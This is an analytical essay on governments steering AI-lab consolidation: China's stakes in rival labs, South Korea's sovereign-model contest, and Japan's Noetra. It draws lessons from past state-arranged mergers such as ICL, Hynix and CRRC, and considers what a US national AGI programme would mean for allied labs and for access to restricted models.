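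The evidence fits a state that is buying stakes in several labs much better than one that is merging them. China Mobile has invested in both Moonshot and DeepSeek. The National AI Industry Investment Fund has too, if the reports about Moonshot's July round are right. A state fund trying to create a single national champion would have little reason to invest in that company's closest rival within weeks.

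The state is choosing favourites to some extent, as China Daily's phrase about champions implies. Its largest recent investments have gone to labs that were already doing well, not to the dozens of less successful ones. But private investors chose these labs first. Meituan led Moonshot's May round, and Liang and Tencent supplied most of the money in DeepSeek's first round. State investors followed in both rounds, on terms that others had set. Tencent and Meituan also each hold shares in both labs, so the state is not the only investor backing both.

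These shareholdings might still help with a merger. An investor in two labs can introduce their managers, share the cost of a deal and lose less if one side gets a bad price. But holding 5% of one company, with almost no votes, isn't enough to force a merger. To do that, Beijing would have to use its regulatory powers, as it did with Manus, and use them against founders who have so far given up very little.

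## South Korea and Japan: selecting or assembling a national AI developer

South Korea and Japan have far fewer AI developers than China and less public money to spend on them, so both governments are concentrating their support. South Korea's science ministry runs a contest in which it eliminates teams until two remain. Japan's economy ministry is funding a single new company that 44 firms set up.

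### How South Korea chose five teams

Fifteen consortia, most of them led by a company, had applied to the South Korean contest by 21 July 2025, according to asiae.co.kr's *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development*. The ministry judged their technical performance, openness and likely effect on the rest of the industry. On 4 August it chose teams led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It rejected the internet company Kakao and the telephone company KT, according to asiae.co.kr's *Naver, SKT, LG, NC, Upstage Selected as "National AI" Teams*. The ministry planned to remove one team every six months.

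Each team had to build a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model that others can adapt. The ministry praised the five for proposing to build theirs from scratch and to let other companies use them commercially, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). The models were supposed to reach at least 95% of the performance of the best systems released worldwide in the previous six months. This target rose as better systems came out, so a team had to improve as fast as OpenAI or Google to stay the same distance behind.

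The state supplied graphics processors (the chips that train AI models), data and help with recruiting researchers. Particle.news' *South Korea Selects Five Consortia for Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project* describes 10 billion won of shared datasets, plus 2.8 billion won (about $2 million) for each team to collect its own data. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, two of the contestants, leased out the processors that the other three teams used until early 2026. When the teams showed their first models in December 2025, The Korea Times put the government's investment at about 200 billion won ($136 million).

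### Naver and the meaning of "from scratch"

asiae.co.kr's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that the ministry removed two teams, Naver Cloud and NC AI, at the first review in January 2026. Most people had expected it to remove one.

NC AI had the lowest score. Naver Cloud scored well enough to continue, but the ministry ruled that its model was not original because Naver had used a vision encoder with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. A vision encoder turns images into numbers that a language model can process. Naver argued that the encoder was replaceable and that it had built the core of the model itself. The ministry allowed teams to borrow a published design but required them, at a minimum, to train the weights themselves.

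Upstage, like Naver, came under suspicion. The head of another Korean AI company accused it of deriving its model from one by Z.ai, then apologised after Upstage presented its training records in public.

The originality rule is stricter than it needs to be to make Korea independent of foreign suppliers, because Alibaba cannot switch off weights that Naver has already downloaded. The rule makes more sense as a test of skill, since a team that has never trained an encoder might struggle if Chinese labs stopped publishing theirs. But it removed one of the country's most experienced developers from the contest over one component.

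The ministry then offered an extra place, which the removed teams could also apply for. Naver Cloud and NC AI did not reapply, and the start-up Motif Technologies won the place.

### The second review and the gap to the frontier

The ministry removed Motif on 18 August 2026. mt.co.kr's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring, which gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert opinion and 25 for user ratings. The four teams' scores were close, with a gap between first and last of 4.0 points on benchmarks, 2.4 on expert opinion and 5.0 on user ratings. The users were 49 professionals and 185 members of the public.

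Motif scored highest of the four on the Artificial Analysis index, which made up part of the benchmark score, and had designed its own model architecture, but the ministry found its model less usable than the others. The news site mt.co.kr treats the user ratings as decisive, but Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said that no single category had settled the outcome and that the public's votes had not changed it. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026) also quotes him as refusing to publish the detailed scores, so outsiders cannot check which account is right.

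The larger problem was that all four teams were far from the target. Motif scored 47 on the index and the leading Claude model scored 63, so South Korea's best entry reached about 75% of the top score, not 95%. (Moonshot's best model scored 46 in November, but the top score was lower by then too, so the two sets of figures probably come from different versions of the index.)

LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remain in the competition. Each is getting roughly 1,000 processors for the second half of 2026, which would cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent. The ministry originally planned to choose two finalists by the end of the year but now expects to do so in February 2027, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

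### A larger project and a possible joint company

By September 2026, the ministry was doubting its own design and reviewing whether to hold the last round, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The ministry kept the contest, but in October it announced a separate "frontier AI" project to begin in March 2027.

The government wants to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in the new project and take shares in return. According to Nam (2026), *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, 3.9 trillion won would go to 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors and 800 billion won to training data. The first sum is about $290,000 per processor, so it presumably also covers servers, buildings and electricity. Private investors would have to match the state's money.

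Ryu said the ministry had asked the contestants whether more processors for each of them would be enough, and they had answered that the country needed to pool its resources. The contestants had a stake in that answer, since any of them might end up running the pooled project. They also conflated pooling resources with adding to them. Combining the three remaining teams' processors would give one team about 3,000, while the new project offers 10,000. Most of the gain would come from spending more, which the government could do without merging the teams.

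One option is a special purpose company, a firm set up for a single task, which the country's top developers would join. If LG, SK Telecom and Upstage moved their model researchers into such a company, the result would be close to a state-directed merger. South Korea has a precedent for this, as its government pushed two memory-chip makers into merging in the 1990s. But single companies and ordinary consortia can also apply, according to IT之家's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament on 23 October that he had not decided on a joint company.

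In testimony described in 서 (2026), *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, Bae also explained why the ministry opened the project to everyone. It had first considered giving the work to the contest's two finalists, but each would have received more than 10,000 processors instead of 1,000, and officials feared accusations of favouritism. Even after a contest of more than a year to find the best developers, the ministry did not feel able to give the winners a much larger prize. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition legislator, objected to the new plan as well. Park put its total at 16 trillion won, of which 11 trillion would be private, and feared a monopoly for one group and pressure on companies to invest.

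The ministry planned to invite applications in December, once parliament had passed the 2027 budget, and to choose the recipient around February, according to 이 (2026) in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*.

### Noetra in Japan

Japan backed a joint company from the start. In December 2025, Japanese newspapers reported that the government would support a new firm set up by SoftBank, the AI start-up Preferred Networks and others to build a large domestic model. The economy ministry selected the firm, now called Noetra, on 30 June 2026, according to TechNews' *打造國產 AI 日本政府將金援軟銀「AI 專案」* (2026).

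Noetra began work on 16 July. Its best-known shareholders are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda (ケータイ Watch, *Noetraら、フィジカルAIに向けて国産AI開発を本格始動 ソフトバンクら44社が出資*, 2026). Preferred Networks' role is less clear. It remains a separate company and signed a capital and business alliance with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries on 31 August (Preferred Networks, *三菱重工とPFN、資本業務提携契約を締結*, 2026).

Japan's government may provide up to 1 trillion yen ($6.2 billion) over five years. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, reports that the amount for the fiscal year ending in March 2027 is 387.3 billion yen and that later payments depend on progress. The money is a subsidy, so, unlike the South Korean plan, it does not appear to make the government a shareholder.

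Noetra will concentrate on "physical AI", which controls robots, vehicles and factory equipment, rather than on catching up with OpenAI. Japanese manufacturers have data in this area that others lack. 快科技's *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, reports the Japanese view that American and Chinese companies spend so much on the most advanced models that Japan can no longer easily catch up. Noetra plans to release a language model by March 2027, add images and speech later, and have a system that can predict what happens in the physical world by 2030. The government will buy about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips for a site in Sakai, near Osaka, but the site will not open until 2028.

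Noetra's president says its purpose is to bring together Japan's scattered AI research, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026). Outside Noetra, the National Institute of Informatics runs another publicly funded programme, which publishes its training data and methods as well as its models. 黒橋 (2026), in *「生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発拠点形成事業」令和7年度実績報告*, counted 149 people there in July, 60 of them research assistants.

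It is also too early to say whether Noetra has reduced the number of Japanese developers. SoftBank and NEC have both built their own language models. If they stop developing them, Noetra will have worked like a merger, but otherwise it will have added another developer.

### Elimination and assembly compared

A contest produces information that a joint company cannot. LG AI Research came first in every category in January (mt.co.kr, 2026), but in August a different team led each one. Motif, which was not among the ministry's first five choices, had the best index score a year later. If the ministry had merged the original five in August 2025, it would have learned none of this, and Motif would have had to compete against a much bigger state-backed rival.

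Japan's ministry has no domestic competitor of similar size against which to judge Noetra's progress. It can compare Noetra's models with foreign ones, but a poor result might reflect either bad management or a smaller budget. Stopping the payments would also be awkward because 44 large companies are involved and there is no obvious replacement.

South Korea's way of getting this information has other drawbacks. The teams build similar models at the same time with few processors each, and the losers' reputations suffer, an effect Ryu himself called a "stigma". The losing teams' work is not necessarily wasted, though. None of the three appears to have merged with a winner or closed. Motif said it would keep developing models, and the ministry offered it no help beyond the programmes open to everyone. Naver Cloud, which belongs to one of the country's largest internet companies, hardly needed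 the state's processors to continue.

Ahn Kwang-seob of Sejong University argued that what happened to the losers over the next six months would show whether the ministry really wanted to build up an industry (서, 2026, *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*). The frontier project offers them a way back, since companies outside the contest may apply. If the ministry founds a joint company, it will have combined the two methods, and it will know much more about its developers than Japan did when it chose Noetra. This sequence seems better than either method alone, although it has taken more than a year in a field where the best models change every few months.

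### The budgets beside OpenAI's

OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 comes to about $137 million a day. The table shows how many days of that spending the public money in each scheme would cover.

| Scheme | Public money | Days of OpenAI's 2026 compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's contest, as of December 2025 | About $136 million | 1 |
| South Korea's frontier project, planned | $3.5 billion | 25 |
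| Noetra, maximum over five years | $6.2 billion | 45 |

Including private money, Park's total for the South Korean project is 16 trillion won, or about $12 billion, which equals nearly three months of OpenAI's spending. South Korea and Japan would also have much less computing power than OpenAI. Roughly assuming that one Rubin processor does the work of five to ten H100s, South Korea's 10,000 would equal 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, and Japan's 27,500 would equal about 140,000 to 275,000. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

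South Korean Second Vice Minister Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and wants a model close to China's best open ones, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. This goal is ambitious but not absurd, because South Korea's total funding is in the same range as DeepSeek's latest funding round and the country can buy Nvidia's newest processors openly.

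Neither scheme is likely to create a pole. Japan has chosen not to compete for the most advanced general models, and South Korea is aiming one level below them. Both would also train on American chips, whose export Washington could block. A merger of South Korea's developers would not remove a pole either, because none of them is one today. A South Korean model as good as China's best would still be valuable insurance against losing access to American models.

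## Mergers that governments arranged in computing, memory chips and trains

If South Korea merged its AI labs, it would have a precedent in the memory chip merger that its government arranged in 1999. Britain backed a merger of its main computer makers in 1968, and China merged its two train makers in 2015. Like today's AI labs, the companies in all three mergers already had products and paying customers.

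| | ICL (Britain) | Hynix (South Korea) | CRRC (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Compete with IBM | Cut debt and duplicate investment | Stop two state firms underbidding each other abroad |
| What the state used | A research grant and a share purchase | The threat of financial sanctions | Its ownership of both companies |
| From agreement to one company | March to September 1968 | May to October 1999 | December 2014 to June 2015 |
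| Five years later | Two old product ranges and an unfinished new one | Profitable again after a rescue by creditors | Dominant at home, small abroad |
| Twenty years later, or now | Part of another British firm and dependent on Japanese chips | One of the two largest makers of computer memory | Still dominant at home, small abroad |

### ICL and the competition with IBM

When Harold Wilson became prime minister in October 1964, he believed the British computer industry would disappear unless the government acted quickly. IBM made perhaps three-quarters of the world's computers. Britain's two main manufacturers were International Computers and Tabulators (ICT) and the computer division of English Electric.

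Ministers wanted ICT and English Electric to merge, but each had just launched a full range of computers that was incompatible with the other's. *ICL Company Research and Development Part 3* (Campbell-Kelly, 1989) reports that by 1967 English Electric had lost so much money on its range that it wanted to leave the business, and that some people at ICT thought the industry had to combine to survive the 1970s. The government then offered a research grant of £25 million to £30 million, and the companies agreed to merge.

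They got about half of that. Hansard (1968), the official record of Parliament, gives the terms Lord Shackleton announced in March 1968. The state would pay £13.5 million towards research over four years and buy shares for another £3.5 million, giving it 10.5% of the new company, International Computers Limited (ICL). ICT's shareholders received 53.5%, and English Electric and the telecommunications firm Plessey 18% each. The government would appoint one director and stay out of daily management. It also chose not to refer the merger to the Monopolies Commission, then the competition authority.

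Shackleton insisted that the firms had joined freely. This seems fair, since one of them wanted to get out anyway. The grant was also fairly small, at about 15% of the £90 million that ICL expected to spend on research and development in its first five years.

ICL started work in September 1968, six months after the announcement, but combining the products took more than a decade. One director said ICL had "the largest range of incompatible computers in the world", according to Classe's *ICL plc*. The company had promised to keep selling both existing ranges while it designed a third to replace them. It announced the first two models of the new range in October 1974, but their operating system was slow and full of bugs. In 1977 ICL began selling software that let customers run old programs on the new machines, which left it supporting four operating systems.

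Campbell-Kelly calls the new design masterly and thinks it was ahead of anything other manufacturers offered. But customers were moving towards small, cheap computers, and the new range took so much money and effort that ICL neglected smaller machines. One of ICL's most successful products of the 1970s was the 2903, a small office machine its engineers put together quickly from existing parts. The government had helped to create ICL specifically to build a new range of large computers, so the merger probably made it harder for the company to change direction.

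ICL also depended on politicians who kept changing their minds. In 1971, during a recession, it laid off more than 3,000 workers, and the new Conservative government refused to help. The same government then provided £40 million in 1972 and 1973, repayable from profits above an agreed level. ICL's profits never reached that level, so it repaid nothing. By June 1976 the state had committed about £60 million in grants, research support and shares, going by the figures in Hansard (1976), and its National Enterprise Board had just bought another 13.9% of the company for nearly £7 million.

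ICL did well for a few years after that. John Garrett, a Labour MP quoted in Hansard (1981), said that its turnover had grown from £150 million in 1972 to £624 million in 1979. Margaret Thatcher's government sold the state's shares for a £24 million profit. The government had to rescue the company within 18 months, because IBM had cut its prices and Britain was in recession.

The industry secretary, Keith Joseph, disliked intervening in business, but he offered to guarantee up to £200 million of bank loans to ICL for two years. He explained to Parliament that some 20 government departments relied on ICL's machines for work such as defence and tax collection (Hansard, *International Computers Ltd*). A government that buys heavily from its national champion may be unable to let it fail.

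ICL repaid the loans, so the guarantee cost taxpayers nothing. The government had made its help conditional on new managers, who cut the workforce from 33,000 to about 20,000, simplified the product range and arranged to use Fujitsu's chip technology. The British telecommunications company STC took over ICL in 1984. Fujitsu bought 80% of ICL in 1990 for $1.2 billion (*Fujitsu Will Buy Control of U.K. Computer Firm*, Los Angeles Times, 1990).

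ICL stayed in British hands for 22 years and was profitable in the early 1990s. It outlasted the computer businesses of two much larger American companies, General Electric and RCA, which had both given up making computers by 1971. But it never became the rival to IBM that Wilson had wanted, and in 1981 IBM's turnover was still 15 times as large as ICL's.

The government backed two other giant mergers in 1968, which produced the carmaker British Leyland and an enlarged General Electric Company (GEC, unrelated to the American firm). *The Industrial Reorganisation Corporation and the 1968 reorganisation of British manufacturing* (2019), which draws on research by the historians Roy Edwards and Anthony Gandy, blames a "blind faith" in size for much of what went wrong. A senior GEC manager admitted in 1969 that the merged company was effectively 180 medium-sized companies. GEC also closed English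 Electric's export office in Japan, although the government had wanted the merger to increase exports.

### Hyundai, LG and the "Big Deal"

The South Korean merger involved much more pressure. The 1997 Asian financial crisis had left conglomerates with enormous debts, and President Kim Dae-jung's government pressed them to swap or combine overlapping businesses in a programme called the "Big Deal". Hyundai Electronics and LG Semicon both made DRAM, the chips that computers use as working memory. Together they would have about 17% of the world market, just behind Samsung's 19%, according to *LG Semicon spartelt tegen in fusieproces* (1998) in the Dutch trade publication Computable.

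When a consultancy recommended that Hyundai control the merged company, LG refused, and the government threatened it with financial sanctions. LG then accepted this in principle but kept disputing the terms. In January 1999 it broke off talks until Hyundai agreed to pay in cash and guarantee the jobs of all 9,600 LG Semicon employees, as Computable's *LG Semicon ligt toch weer dwars* (1999) reports.

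The government made LG sell, but LG got a higher price by resisting. Hyundai agreed to pay 2.56 trillion won ($2.15 billion) for about 60% of the shares in LG Semicon, a price that Newlands, a trade journalist, described as more than double its original offer. Newlands also reported that around 30 highly skilled research engineers had left LG Semicon for foreign competitors, mostly because they did not want to work for Hyundai.

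The two companies signed the contract in May 1999 and merged in October. A team with equal numbers from each side planned the integration. According to SK hynix's *Hyundai Receives 91.22 Million LG Semicon Shares on July 7*, Hyundai expected the merger to bring new chips to market six to twelve months sooner and to save about $6 billion over five years, partly by not duplicating production lines that cost $2.5 billion each.

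The merger did not solve the debt problem. Hyundai took on LG Semicon's debts, which brought its total to about $8 billion, according to Tech Monitor. Memory prices collapsed in 2001. The company, which changed its name to Hynix that year, survived because its creditors repeatedly agreed to support it. It lost more than 1.9 trillion won in 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Semiconductor Industry and South Korea’s Hynix Corporation*.

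Foreign competitors disputed that these creditors were acting on their own. Micron, an American memory maker, campaigned against the support as a government bailout, and the United States imposed a 44% duty on Hynix's chips. IndustryWeek's *USTR Hails WTO Turnaround Korean Semiconductors* reports that a World Trade Organization (WTO) appeal ruling left that duty in place in 2005. Japan also imposed a duty. According to *Japan–Countervailing Duties on Dynamic Random Access Memories from Korea*, a WTO panel reviewing Japan's duty found that South Korea had directed private creditors to take part in the October 2001 rescue, but it did not accept Japan's similar claim about a second rescue in December 2002.

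Micron nearly bought Hynix in 2002, but Hynix's board rejected the sale. Ten years later, its creditors finally found a Korean buyer, SK Telecom, which paid about 3.4 trillion won for 21% of the company. The company, now called SK hynix, overtook Samsung in DRAM in early 2025, with 36% of the market, and made a net profit of 43 trillion won ($32 billion) that year. Much of this comes from high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM that sit next to the processors in AI systems.

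SK hynix's success seems to be weak evidence for merging AI labs. The company introduced its first high-bandwidth memory in 2013, 14 years after the merger and a year after SK bought in. SK's investment, an early bet on an unusual product and the sudden growth of AI seem to explain today's profits much better than Kim's programme does.

In Japan, NEC and Hitachi combined their DRAM businesses in 1999, the same year as Hyundai and LG did in South Korea, and formed a company later called Elpida. The Japanese state helped to finance it in 2009, but unlike the merged Korean company, Elpida went bankrupt, and Micron bought it after the 2012 bankruptcy.

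The merger may still have helped. A larger company was harder for creditors to abandon in 2001, and LG's former site at Cheongju is now one of SK hynix's main production centres. Perhaps neither Hyundai nor LG would have survived the slump alone, though LG might have come through it quite well without Hyundai's debts.

The government's decision to keep two memory makers probably mattered too. When Samsung fell behind in high-bandwidth memory for AI, South Korea still had SK hynix. If Kim had merged all three memory makers, the combined company might have made Samsung's mistake and left the country without an alternative.

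The rest of the programme went less well. The other main swap, which involved Samsung's car business and Daewoo, collapsed, according to Tech Monitor.

### CRRC and the attempt at a European champion

China's merger was the easiest of the three because the state owned both companies. The state had created them in the early 2000s by splitting one state-owned train maker into a northern company, CNR, and a southern one, CSR. The two competed at home and later abroad, where they sometimes undercut each other badly. In Argentina in 2013, CSR reportedly bid little more than half CNR's price.

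The government decided that this competition was costing China money. In December 2014 the companies announced that CSR would absorb CNR by issuing 1.1 new shares for each CNR share, and the combined company, CRRC, was formed on 1 June 2015. Both companies had stock market investors, as Hygon and Sugon did, but here the state held a majority and could decide on the merger quickly.

CRRC became the world's largest train maker, with revenue of about 215 billion yuan in 2018 and a net profit of 13 billion. This is weak evidence that the merger worked, because the two companies together already dominated the Chinese market, and China was building more high-speed railway than the rest of the world combined.

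CRRC has had less success abroad. In early 2019, more than 90% of its business was still in China. That December, the US Congress barred transit agencies from using federal money to buy trains from Chinese state-owned companies. CRRC also kept bidding low, though no longer against a Chinese competitor. In 2024 it reportedly offered trains to Bulgaria for about half the price of its Spanish rival Talgo, then withdrew after the European Commission opened an investigation into its subsidies.

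In September 2017 Europe's largest train makers, Siemens of Germany and Alstom of France, responded to CRRC by proposing to merge their rail businesses too. Siemens would own half of the new group, and Alstom's chief executive would run it from France. They expected annual sales of €15.3 billion and promoted the group as a "European Champion", according to DW's *EU blocks Siemens-Alstom merger*. CRRC would still have been almost twice as large, with revenue equivalent to roughly €27 billion.

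The French and German governments strongly supported the merger of Siemens' and Alstom's rail businesses, but the European Commission prohibited it on 6 February 2019. The Commission objected to its effect on railway signalling and very high-speed trains, where the two companies were each other's main competitors in Europe. It thought enough competition would remain in metros and most other trains. Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, said the merger would have led to higher prices for signalling systems and the next generation of very high-speed trains, as quoted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Mergers*.

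The companies replied that they had to prepare for Chinese competition, but Vestager's staff found little sign of it. The International Bar Association's *Competition law* reports their finding that no Chinese supplier had ever taken part in a European signalling tender or delivered a very high-speed train outside China. Siemens and Alstom had also offered to sell parts of their businesses to competitors. They considered this enough to address every concern, according to Siemens (2019), but the Commission did not.

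France and Germany then called for changes to the merger rules. Their argument has some force, because a competition authority that looks only a few years ahead may miss a rival that takes ten years to arrive. But seven years later, Vestager's forecast has held up fairly well. ZEW's *A Merger of the Main Competitors in Europe*, a comment from a German economic research institute, raises a more basic objection, that it is hard to justify creating a champion at the expense of European customers, who in this case were railway companies and their passengers.

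Alstom instead bought the train business of Canada's Bombardier in 2021, with the Commission's approval, and then struggled with some of the contracts it had taken over. In 2024 it had to raise about €1 billion from shareholders.

The European Commission could stop the merger of Siemens and Alstom because it does not answer to the French or German government. British ministers faced no such obstacle in 1968, when one of them decided not to refer the ICL merger to the competition authority. A merger may also need approval from foreign regulators. Hyundai needed clearance from the United States and the European Union to buy another South Korean company, and an American AI lab with large sales in Europe might need EU clearance to merge.

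### Lessons for AI labs and the limits of three cases

The pressure that worked on LG would be hard to repeat with most AI labs. South Korean conglomerates in 1998 needed loans from banks that the government could influence. American labs rely on shareholders and cloud companies for money, and a grant like the one that brought ICL together would have to be far larger to interest them. The Chinese government owned a majority of CNR and CSR, but neither it nor the US government owns a majority of any leading lab. A financial crisis could weaken the labs' resistance to a merger, as one weakened LG's.

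All three mergers produced a single company within about six months of agreement, but that is a poor guide to how long it takes people to work together on one product. Moving to one product may be easier for a merged AI lab than it was for ICL, whose customers had written programs for particular computers and kept them for many years. Many users of an AI model can switch to another within days, so a merged lab could drop one of its models much faster than ICL could drop a range of computers.

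The software and hardware that labs use for training would be harder to combine. Google trains its models mostly on chips it designs itself, and OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia's. If the two labs merged, their engineers would have to rewrite a lot of code or run two separate systems for some time. They would also have to choose between research plans, as ICL's engineers did when supporters of at least three designs argued over the new range.

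Foreign governments reacted strongly to two of the mergers, but at different points. Hyundai bought LG Semicon without major opposition, and foreign governments imposed duties only after the bailout. CRRC's size was enough to prompt the Siemens and Alstom plan before CRRC had won much business in Europe. This suggests that a merger of AI labs could provoke a response even if it did not produce better models.

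These cases cannot show how often such mergers succeed. They are well known partly because they were large and had striking results. A different selection could easily look better or worse, and adding British Leyland, GEC and the failed Daewoo swap would make the record look bad. But most companies founded in 1968 have disappeared, with or without government help, so long survival is a demanding test of a merger.

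Larger studies avoid some of this problem, though they mostly cover ordinary mergers. *Evidence for the Effects of Mergers on Market Power and Efficiency* (Blonigen and Pierce, 2016) examined American manufacturing plants and found that mergers raised markups, the gap between price and production cost, by roughly 15% to 50%, with no significant gain in productivity on average. If AI labs behaved similarly, a merged lab would charge more without doing better research. A government might accept this if it mainly wanted security or more time for safety work, neither of which the study measures.

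*Industrial Policy and Competition* (Aghion, Cai, Dewatripont and colleagues, 2015) used data on medium and large Chinese companies from 1998 to 2007 and found that state support such as subsidies and tax breaks raised productivity more when officials gave it to competitive industries or spread it across more companies. This finding favours China's way of supporting AI over a single champion, but it may not hold for frontier models. A factory can still buy better machines with a tenth of a subsidy, but if ten labs divide a scarce supply of chips, none of them may have enough to train a leading model.

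## Allied countries' labs under a US national AGI programme

A single American AGI project would affect labs in allied countries, because nearly all of them depend on American owners, chips or cloud services. The US government could absorb a foreign lab, cut it off, or license it to use some of the project's models. The lab's home government could join with others to build a rival project.

How a US national AGI programme would affect an allied country's lab depends largely on who owns or funds the lab. Google DeepMind, in London, has an American parent, while Mistral and Cohere are independent but rely heavily on American chips. Public money funds other efforts, including the South Korean and Japanese schemes and the large computing centres that the European Union is planning.

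| | Google DeepMind | Mistral and Cohere | Publicly backed efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington's levers | Power over the parent company; visas and security clearance for staff | Export controls on chips; American cloud contracts; job offers to staff | Export controls on chips |
| The home government's levers | Investment-screening law; staff who want to stay | Investment-screening law; public contracts; data centres at home | Funding; its own data centres; essential suppliers such as ASML |
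| Likeliest outcome | Absorption | Licensed access to American models, while building weaker ones | Licensed access, or a place in a rival coalition |

### Access to restricted American models in 2026

American officials and companies already decide which allies can use some of the strongest models, and in 2026 they changed their minds several times.

Most of the trouble concerned Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic at first offered it only to selected organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had a preview in April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Decoder reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency discussed the model with Anthropic but could not test it. In May, Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase could check their defences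 against Mythos, but European banks, software companies and governments could not, according to Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Around 1 June, Anthropic offered the EU access, the first expansion beyond the United States and Britain according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model on general sale. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that the company had to switch both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. The government has not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic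 “Export Controls Directive*. Two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and institutions, which *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) describes as American.

Britain's access proved insecure too. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

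The White House reversed this decision by 11 October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interprets the change as a softer American stance on international safety work. The reversal also shows that a close ally can regain access within weeks by asking. But AISI still needs the consent of both the companies and Washington, and testing a model before release gives it much less access than free use would.

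A merger would make this kind of exclusion more complete. While AISI lacked Mythos 5.1, it could still test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If one merged lab had made both models, a single refusal would have left AISI without either.

### Tube Alloys, the Quebec Agreement and the McMahon Act

Britain has already merged a strategic research programme into an American one, and it lost access soon after the work succeeded.

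In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that an atomic bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. The figure was much too low, but it persuaded the British government to take the idea seriously. A scientific committee reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and that autumn the government set up a programme under the cover name Tube Alloys. Britain was then ahead of the United States. When Franklin Roosevelt suggested in October 1941 that the two countries might run the work jointly, the British responded coolly, partly because they doubted American security.

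They soon regretted it. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Winston Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" and that the country would soon have little to contribute to a "merger". By January 1943 the Americans were spending far more, and they stopped sharing anything that Britain could not use during the war.

Churchill and Roosevelt restored cooperation on the atomic bomb with the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or sharing information about it. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian supervised the arrangement. Churchill also let the American president decide what commercial benefit Britain would get after the war.

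Most of Britain's leading bomb scientists then moved to North America. About two dozen worked at Los Alamos, and others helped with uranium enrichment, but the Americans kept the British out of the plutonium plant at Hanford. One member of the British team, Klaus Fuchs, was spying for the Soviet Union.

In September 1944 the two leaders agreed to continue full cooperation after the war. Roosevelt died the following April, and American officials could not find their copy of the agreement. Congress knew nothing about either deal when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act. The Act made it a crime to share atomic secrets with any foreign country, including Britain.

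British ministers decided in January 1947 to build their own atomic bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and Britain tested the bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952. The United States resumed close cooperation in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb. Between 1947 and 1958, Britain gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used nuclear weapons.

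An ally that joins an American AGI project should want more than a president's promise, since Congress can overrule it. It should also keep some ability to continue alone. Britain was able to continue its nuclear work alone because its scientists came home with most of what they needed to know and it could still get uranium.

### Google DeepMind's position

DeepMind resembles the British bomb effort in some ways. It started early, in London in 2010, and then needed American money and hardware. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain team in 2023. Like the British physicists, DeepMind's researchers have skills that would be very valuable to an American project.

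The biggest difference is ownership. The British government owned Tube Alloys, so Churchill could trade its knowledge for a share in the American programme. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so Washington would negotiate with Alphabet, which could sign a contract giving the project access to DeepMind's models and computing power without asking Britain to join.

Britain might be able to interfere under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers review deals in sensitive fields, including AI, that give someone control of a company or of assets such as research and designs. In 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They could perhaps attach conditions to a transfer of DeepMind's research, but they could hardly recover model weights that Google had already copied to American data centres.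 Using the Act against the United States would also be far more awkward than using it against a Chinese buyer.

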